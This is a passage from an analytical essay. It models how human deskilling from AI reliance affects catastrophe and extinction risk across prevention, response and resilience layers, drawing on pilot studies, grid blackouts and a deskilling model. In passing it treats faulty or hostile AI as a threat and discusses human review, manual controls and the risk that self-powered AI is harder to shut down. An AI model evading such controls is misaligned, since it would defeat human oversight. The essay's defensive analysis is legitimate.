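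But people may have needed the same skill for another layer. AI that is reliable on ordinary days doesn't keep the power on after a global catastrophe, so u for resilience would stay at 0.9. If less everyday practice raised h for resilience from 0.4 to 0.6, that layer's probability of failure would rise from 0.37 to 0.55. The improvement in prevention would reduce the total by about 5%, while the damage to resilience would raise it by almost half. For example, repairing ordinary power faults might prepare crews for a much larger disaster.

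### What still works after the first layer fails

Like g and e, the values of u for response and resilience apply after earlier layers have failed, when AI may be much harder to get. An AI service that is down for one hour a month has a u of about 0.001 on an ordinary day, but its u could be close to 1 during a large cyberattack.

The length of an interruption also matters. Gan and Gan compared short, scattered interruptions with longer ones, with the checker out of action for a fifth of the time in both cases. Longer interruptions made a first unit of human skill worth about 80% more during an interruption, but about 20% less while the checker was working. An organisation that weighs only expected costs therefore has least reason to train people while the checker is working, which is when training is easiest.

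Some disasters would leave much more AI working than others. A pandemic might kill enormous numbers of people but leave enough at work to keep power stations and data centres running. If that lowered u for resilience from 0.9 to 0.2, lost skill would make extinction 2.1 times as likely in the pandemic example, rather than 3.1 times. The total with AI and deskilling would be 0.0070, less than half of the 0.0160 for skilled people without AI. Whether humanity is safer than it was without AI, given the same loss of skill, can therefore depend on the disaster.

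### Common causes across layers

One event can remove AI from several layers at once. Suppose that AI is unavailable 5% of the time in every layer, with m and h as before. In one version, the layers have independent outages. In the other, all three depend on the same AI service and lose it together. The table gives the chance that all three layers fail.

| | Independent outages | One shared outage |
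|---|---|---|
| Skill kept | 0.0023 | 0.0027 |
| Skill lost | 0.0030 | 0.0083 |

Sharing a service does little harm as long as people keep their skills, because they can cope reasonably well without it. Once they lose those skills, sharing it makes extinction 2.7 times as likely. The service is down only 5% of the time, but those outages account for 77% of the risk.

The formula with conditional probabilities still works here if u changes from layer to layer. With skill lost, the chance that the AI service is out rises from 5% at the start to 17% once prevention has failed and 46% once response has failed too, because each failure is evidence of an outage. A planner who measured the availability of each layer separately and multiplied the results would get 0.0030 and miss most of the risk.

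In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) make a similar point about AI safety methods. Using several adds no more protection than using one if they always fail together.

A shared AI service is only one possible common cause. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that prevention and recovery may depend on the same institutions and infrastructure. The event that removes the AI can also create the emergency, much as the attack on Ukraine's grid both cut the power and disabled the controls.

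### Events that are too fast and dangers that are new

If a disaster moves too fast for people to intervene, as in the last minute before the Iberian collapse, h is close to 1 however skilled they are. If skilled people would fail 95% of the time, losing all their skill could raise their failure rate by only 5 percentage points, and this would matter only when the AI was unavailable. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) cites a study suggesting that automation may be better at handling failures when time is critical, while people should take over in most other cases.

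Cotton-Barratt and colleagues expect automation to produce more large systems with no people in the loop, and perhaps new ways for damage to cascade through them. If so, human skill would be irrelevant to the response in more disasters. But they also note that what counts as too fast depends on how quickly people and institutions can respond. Lost skill could slow the response, so that an event well-practised people would have caught in time becomes too fast to stop.

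Unfamiliar dangers cause the opposite problem, because people are most likely to need their own judgement when facing them. An AI that screens for known pathogens may be nearly always available but could be useless against a kind of threat it was not designed to recognise. If u were 0.6 for such threats, doubling h would raise the chance that prevention fails from 0.16 to 0.28. The true value of h might also be higher than routine tests suggest because, as Gan and Gan note, a checker that fails when the work moves outside its range leaves people with unfamiliar cases.

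This matters especially for extinction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that an event that could kill everybody would probably have some feature, or combination of features, without precedent in human history. A low u for familiar dangers is therefore weak evidence that prevention would work against such an event. The researchers recommend regular searches for new risks, and organisations that pass warnings on to the people who can act.

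Prevention can fail even when everyone understands the danger and all the AI systems work. Countries may continue a harmful activity because each gains from it, or fight a war that leaves all of them worse off. The formula has no separate term for the ability to reach agreement. We could include such failures in m, but that would hide their cause and would not show whether relying on AI makes agreement easier or harder.

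### From small cases to extinction

The cases are far smaller than the event the calculation describes. People in them could still get outside help, for example from a working national grid or a paid expert. Survivors of a global catastrophe might have no comparable help, so the cases may understate how much skill survivors would need.

However, small cases may also exaggerate the effect on extinction, since humanity survives if even a few groups can feed themselves. In the pandemic example, doubling h for resilience raises the total more than any other single change, but it is hard to justify because subsistence farmers do not depend on AI. If deskilling left h for resilience unchanged, it would make extinction only 1.6 times as likely, instead of 3.1 times.

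The doubling in the other layers is not based on measurement either. In the Polish study, the size of the change in h depends on how many patients really had growths. If 40% did, doctors missed 29% of them before AI arrived and 44% afterwards, a rise of about half. But Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss in Norway, and *Augmentation or erosion?* concludes that the medical evidence cannot establish how large or lasting such effects are. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD review of several studies in which people performed better with generative AI, but no better, and sometimes worse, once they lost access. This only partly supports a higher h, because losing an advantage is not the same as doing worse than before.

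Skill might also return during a long emergency. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the group with the best checker caught 21.5% of errors at the start of an interruption and 71.5% after ten periods of retraining. *AI Debris* (2026), a paper on what failed AI systems leave behind, warns that ability may not return by itself when an organisation removes the AI, because the organisation may lack skilled staff and the knowledge they carried in their heads. The calculation therefore needs different values of h for the first day of a disaster and for its fifth year.

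*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* reports that most studies of people working with AI are short laboratory experiments, and that the proposed chains from one failure to the next remain largely untested. Good evidence for one link in a chain does not establish the others. For example, a trial can show that engineers become worse at finding errors without showing that anyone would miss the particular error that leads to a catastrophe.

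*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains that even a careful calculation of a very small risk can mislead, because the result holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose a study puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the study is wrong, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is wrong. The overall chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the study's figure.

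Ord and colleagues advise checking the theory, the model and the arithmetic separately. The arithmetic here is simple, so any mistake is much more likely to be in the model. For example, it may be wrong to treat a whole layer of defence as a single task with one failure rate, and more precise inputs would not fix that.

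## Where safeguards should go

The calculation is too rough to set a budget, but it separates the factors a safeguard can change. Practice lowers h, the rate at which people fail without AI. Backup AI lowers u, the chance that AI is unavailable when people need it. Keeping h low also requires controls that work by hand, because without them even skilled people would almost always fail.

| Safeguard | What it changes | Layers it mainly serves |
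|---|---|---|
| Regular practice without AI | Unaided skill | Response and resilience, and prevention when AI is the threat |
| Controls that work by hand | Whether people can use their skill | Response |
| Plans and manuals on paper | Whether people can find out what to do | Response and resilience |
| AI on local computers with their own power | Chance of unavailability | Response and resilience |
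| Several unrelated AI suppliers | Chance of unavailability | Prevention and, in smaller emergencies, response |

### What pilots keep and what they lose

Airlines have dealt with this problem for decades, because autopilots and navigation computers do much of the flying but pilots have to take over when these systems fail. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) used a Boeing 747 simulator to test 16 airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 hours of experience. All had once trained to fly on basic instruments alone, but only two still practised it even occasionally.

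The pilots' hand-flying had survived well. Without the autopilot or the display that shows pilots how to steer, they went off course in only one of 48 attempts during the arrival. They were much worse at keeping track of the flight. When the researchers took away the navigation computer, the pilots had to navigate by charts and radio beacons, a skill none of them still practised. Seven misjudged the point where a pilot who cannot land must climb away, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three descended too low. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error. Nearly all of them could still tune the radio equipment, so the trouble was mostly knowing where they were and what had to happen next.

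The researchers also gave the pilots faulty instruments and secretly switched off the warnings. The pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong. But five of them never compared the faulty altimeter with the others, and all five strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 pilots followed the readings until the stall warning went off. The ability to check a reading against other evidence seems harder to keep than the ability to steer. Petrov needed a similar ability when he weighed the computer's alert against the satellite picture.

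Nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, so the study cannot show how much skill each had lost. But Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment with a similar result. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. Their control of the aircraft held up surprisingly well, but their memory for procedures and their sense of the aircraft's position had worsened significantly.

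Practice should focus on the skills that fade without it. A pilot who steers by hand along a route the computer has worked out is exercising a skill that lasts anyway. On a power grid, closing a breaker probably needs less rehearsal than deciding in what order to reconnect a network. Rehearsing familiar faults may not be enough. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest, perhaps because their training covered only a few well-known failures.

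A cheaper safeguard would be to have people follow the machine's work closely as it runs. Navigation errors were more common among pilots whose thoughts wandered more often. This suggests that attentive supervision might preserve skill, but it may just mean that better pilots concentrate more. Casner and colleagues doubt that people can stay focused on a system that seldom fails.

Current American guidance covers both kinds of skill. *Flightpath Management* (2022), issued by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, recommends that every pilot be fully able to fly the aircraft by hand and always know where it is going and where it should be going. It also recommends that airlines choose suitable moments for manual flying on ordinary flights, so that pilots don't depend on occasional simulator sessions. The guidance is not legally binding. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, was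 still recommending it in May 2026 to private and corporate operators as well as airlines.

### How much practice is enough

Neither the study nor the guidance tells an employer how much practice to require. *The enrichment paradox*, the 2026 model in which skill collapses once AI becomes capable enough, does offer figures. Its equation for skill is

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

where H is skill, from 0 for none to 1 for full skill, and dH/dt is how fast it changes. D is the share of tasks that people hand to AI, α is how fast people learn, and β is how fast they forget.

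The first part of the equation is learning. People learn only from the tasks they still do themselves, so this part includes 1 − D. They learn slowly when they have little skill to build on or little left to learn. The small constant ε, set at 0.01, lets someone with no skill start learning. The second part is forgetting, which speeds up as people hand over more tasks to AI. In a second equation, D rises when AI is better than people at the work or when others around them rely on it.

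The researchers simulated 100 people using an AI with 90% of an expert's ability. Without compulsory practice, average skill settled at 0.159 of full skill. When people had to do 20% of their tasks without AI, it settled at 0.305. The paper's headline claim that this preserves "92% more capability" is correct only relative to 0.159. Its introduction says the 20% rule preserves the majority of human capability, but 0.305 is less than a third of full skill and below 0.5, which the researchers treat as the threshold for resilience. Only the strictest rule they tried, 40% of tasks without AI, kept average skill above that threshold, at 0.528.

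Skill also rose when the AI failed more often, from 0.127 with no failures to 0.346 when it failed a quarter of the time. This is not a good reason to want unreliable AI, because failures help in the model only by making people practise, and planned practice does nearly as well. In the simulation with 20% compulsory practice, the AI also failed 5% of the time, so people worked unaided for about as long as they did when it failed a quarter of the time, and skill reached 0.305. An organisation can schedule practice for a quiet day, whereas a failure may come during an emergency. The researchers recommend deliberate practice, which they compare to fire drills.

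The model's figures have a weak basis. To estimate how fast endoscopists forget, the researchers chose the value of β that reproduces the 21% fall in detection at the Polish centres after 12 weeks. Some value of β will always match a single measurement, so, as they concede, the match is no evidence for the model. They also treated the whole fall as lost skill, although changes in the patients or less effort might explain part of it.

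The estimate for pilots is weaker still. The researchers cite a failure rate of 38% to 44% and treat the lower figure as a 38% loss of skill over 20 years. These percentages match two results from Casner and colleagues, in which six and seven of the 16 pilots made an error, although the researchers cite a different study. Treating a failure rate as a loss of skill assumes that nearly every pilot would once have passed, which nobody had checked.

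The learning rate matters even more. The researchers set it at 1.0 when they estimated forgetting, but at 0.05 in the simulations. If people permanently hand over 80% of their tasks and forget at the rate used in the simulations, 0.03, then by the equation above their skill settles at 88% of its full level with the higher learning rate and at less than 1% with the lower one. Doing one in five tasks themselves could therefore be plenty of practice or almost useless, depending on the learning rate, which nobody has measured for people working with AI.

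The model does fit a larger set of data, 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. But the researchers used internet adoption as a proxy for delegation to AI, and many other things changed in schools over those years. They acknowledge that the fit does not establish a cause and that the sudden collapse is a hypothesis rather than something anyone has observed.

They also measured AI's capability by dividing its scores on four tests, including medical and bar exams, by human experts' scores. GPT-4 had already passed the danger point of about 0.85 on this scale in March 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in 2025. A bar exam is a poor measure of how much of a lawyer's work AI can take over. The scale also stops at 1, so an AI that equals experts on these tests gets the same score as one that is far better than they are.

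The claim that lost skill is practically irreversible doesn't follow from the equation either. According to the paper's supplement, people who start with no skill and stop using AI would need about 2,000 time steps to regain half of full skill. Solving the equation with the same values gives about 92, much closer to the 78 reported elsewhere in the paper. The general idea that practice preserves skill is sound, but employers should not use this model to set practice hours. Regular tests of what people can do without AI would be a better guide.

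### Equipment and plans that work without AI

Practice is of little use if the equipment accepts commands only from a computer. The Ukrainian blackout of 2015 drew the US Congress's attention to this problem. *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019), a report by the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, noted that Ukraine ran its grid by hand more than most American utilities did, and that the attack could have been worse. The bill of the same name proposed a two-year pilot programme to find new kinds of weakness in energy systems and test remedies, including "analog and nondigital control systems", as Utility Dive reported. It became law in December 2019 as part of a defence bill.

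The Senate committee's version authorised $10 million for the pilot and $1.5 million for a working group. Utilities could choose whether to take part, and the government gained no new power to regulate them. The Department of Energy's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force* lists the main results:

- a national strategy for considering cyberattacks from the start when engineers design energy systems;
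- a searchable guide to more than 75 security standards;
- a reference design for the control systems of electricity companies;
- 20 categories of security weakness in industrial control systems.

The Department of Energy's *CESER’s Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force Shares Jointly-Developed Work Portfolio* (2022) lists 35 contributing organisations, and standards bodies took up parts of the work. But none of the listed results is a tested manual control. At the end of 2025, six years after the law passed, the department still described the final report as coming soon.

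The law therefore seems to have shifted from response to prevention. Its sponsors were impressed by crews who restored power by hand, but most of what the programme published helps utilities to keep attackers out. The design strategy is a partial exception, since it also covers ways to limit the damage from a successful attack. Better security is worth having, but crews still need switches they can close by hand when it fails. That need may grow, because the Department of Energy's *CESER Strategic Plan 2026-2030* supports using AI to modernise the grid.

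Utilities would not have to make everything manual. In 2016 E&E News described a proposal by three grid security specialists to put more people and non-programmable backup controls only into the most vital parts of the grid. Unlike most safeguards, an isolated manual control works whether the AI is missing or hostile. It still needs someone who knows how to use it, and realistic exercises such as black-start tests can check the equipment and the crew together.

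Plans need the same protection as switches. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend that responders keep their capabilities ready at all times, have plans they can carry out quickly, and store plans for a power cut somewhere other than on a computer. Paper is cheap and needs no electricity, but someone has to reprint the plan after each important change, and the night shift has to know where to find it.

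### AI that still works in an emergency

A more ambitious safeguard is to keep some AI running through the disaster. An organisation could store a model on its own computers and power them with batteries, solar panels or a generator, so that the AI would work without the internet or the company that made it. An inexperienced crew could then use it to work through a restart, or a new farmer could use it to decide when to sow.

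In the pandemic example from the last section, after people had lost their skills, response had a 30% chance of being unavailable and resilience had a 90% chance. Backup AI would have to cut these to 10% and 30% to help as much as restoring everybody's skill. That looks achievable for response, which may last days or weeks, but much harder for resilience, because computers wear out and survivors could not make new chips. A severe solar storm or a high-altitude nuclear explosion might also damage the backup at the same time as the grid.

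These figures assume that the backup is as good as the AI people normally use. A model small enough for a cheap computer would probably make more mistakes, and a beginner would not notice them. Printed manuals last longer than computers but cannot answer questions. Survivors would get the most from both by using the AI to learn from the manuals while the computers lasted, instead of asking it for one instruction at a time.

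Using several AI suppliers is mainly a safeguard for prevention and for everyday work. It helps when one supplier has a technical fault, but much less if the suppliers share a data centre, depend on the same power grid or answer to the same government, as American AI companies found in June 2026. Before paying for a second supplier, a company could ask which single events would stop both.

Backup AI helps only if people can trust it. If the model itself is faulty or hostile, a local copy will have the same problem, and a generator will keep that copy running. A second supplier's model helps only if it doesn't share the first one's flaws. Backup AI could even make matters worse, because systems with their own power supply are harder to switch off. An older model that people had tested for years and kept offline might still be trustworthy, but it could be too weak to catch the errors of a much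 more capable one. When AI is the threat, it is safer to invest in people who can review its work, controls it cannot access, and plans it cannot alter.

### Comparing the layers

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise planners to ask which layer's chance of failure they could halve the most times. Their rule gives the following results for the two examples in the last section when people regain full skill in only one of the three layers.

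| Layer in which people regain full skill | Fall in extinction risk from a pandemic | Fall in extinction risk from a faulty or hostile AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 9% | 47% |
| Response | 32% | 47% |
| Resilience | 49% | 49% |

If the threat is a pandemic, resilience looks like the best place to restore skill and prevention the worst. If the threat is AI, all three layers are almost equally good.

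Costs could easily change this order. In the pandemic example, the 49% cut from resilience is almost one halving, the 32% cut from response is about half of one, and the 9% cut from prevention is about an eighth of one. If, to use invented figures, restoring skill costs $100 million for prevention, which needs only a small number of specialists, $1 billion for response and $2 billion for resilience, then each billion dollars gives 1.3 halvings for prevention, 0.55 for response and 0.48 for resilience, which reverses the order. Response is a better buy than resilience if resilience costs more than about 1.8 times as much, and prevention is a better buy than resilience if resilience costs more than about seven times as much.

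The 49% for resilience is also the least certain figure in the table, because subsistence farmers may have lost little skill to AI. If so, response would come first for the pandemic, and prevention and response would tie for the threat from AI. Helping those farmers keep their skills may be a better investment in resilience than teaching city dwellers to plough.

People who also care about smaller disasters have another reason to favour prevention and response. Grid crews who can restart a network by hand would be useful in any long blackout, whereas most training for life after a global catastrophe would be useful only if one happened. But teaching more people to grow food could save a great many lives in such a catastrophe, even if it hardly changed the chance of extinction.

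### Skills that are not worth keeping

An obvious objection is that practising a job wastes effort if a machine does it better, because people could spend that time on something else. *The enrichment paradox* includes a version of this argument with two skills, in which people use the time AI saves them on one to improve the other. They end up slightly better off, but only while AI remains poor at the second skill.

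The objection is right about most skills. A skill is worth preserving for this purpose only if people would need it when AI is absent or suspect, and would have time to use it. Spanish grid operators, for example, have much more reason to practise restarting the grid than switching reactors by hand, because they might have to restart it without their usual systems and could not learn how in an afternoon. People also don't need to keep practising skills that they could relearn from a book before they needed them.

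The objection gets stronger as AI improves, because practising without it means giving up more output. The modelling paper estimates that one AI-free day a week loses about 20% of that day's output, or 4% of the week's. If AI doubles what people produce, the loss rises to 10% of the week's output, and if AI multiplies it by ten, to 18%. Few employers would accept this for all their staff. But if only one employee in 20 kept up the skill, the loss would be between 0.5% and 0.9%. A small reserve makes sense for judging AI's work or teaching others, but less sense for jobs such as visiting hundreds of substations, which need many people at once.

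Practice can also harm the people it is meant to protect. A doctor who works without AI to stay sharp may miss a growth that the AI would have marked. Hospitals could reduce this risk by having doctors practise on recorded examinations, or give their own opinion before they see the AI's. Reviewers of AI-written code can likewise practise on programs with deliberately planted faults.

### Who would pay

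Employers have little reason to pay for skills they may never need. Lovett (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, compares a profession's expertise to a shared pasture. A firm that stops training beginners keeps all the savings, while every firm that may one day need an expert shares the loss. If it keeps training them, it pays the full cost and may lose them to a competitor.

Lovett predicts that whole professions will decline, but notes that communities have often managed shared resources successfully by agreeing on rules. Licensed professions have an advantage here because a regulator could require every pilot or doctor to show that they can work without AI, so no employer would lose out by paying for the practice. Most software engineers have no such licence, although they may be the people who have to find faults in a dangerous AI.

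For some skills, it is fairly clear who should pay. Utilities could recover the cost of crews and manual controls through electricity bills, since their customers benefit from shorter blackouts. AI developers could pay for independent human reviewers, because they create the risk that the reviewers guard against. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest using insurance to make those who run risky activities bear the expected cost of accidents. Insurance would work for moderate accidents but not for extinction, because nobody would be left to make or pay a claim.

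Nobody buys resilience in ordinary times, and its benefits would go to people in every country, including those not yet born, so governments or charities would have to pay for most of it. A government may spend little even after a conspicuous warning. The $11.5 million in the Senate committee's energy bill came to less than four cents per American.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI and want governments to do more. They probably mean something broader than the third layer, including much of what Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call response. If resilience is neglected, extra money should achieve more there than in a layer that is already well funded. Joint exercises for grid crews, with controls they can work by hand, would be a reasonable start. They would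 partly pay for themselves by shortening ordinary blackouts, so a government could justify them even if it thought extinction very unlikely.
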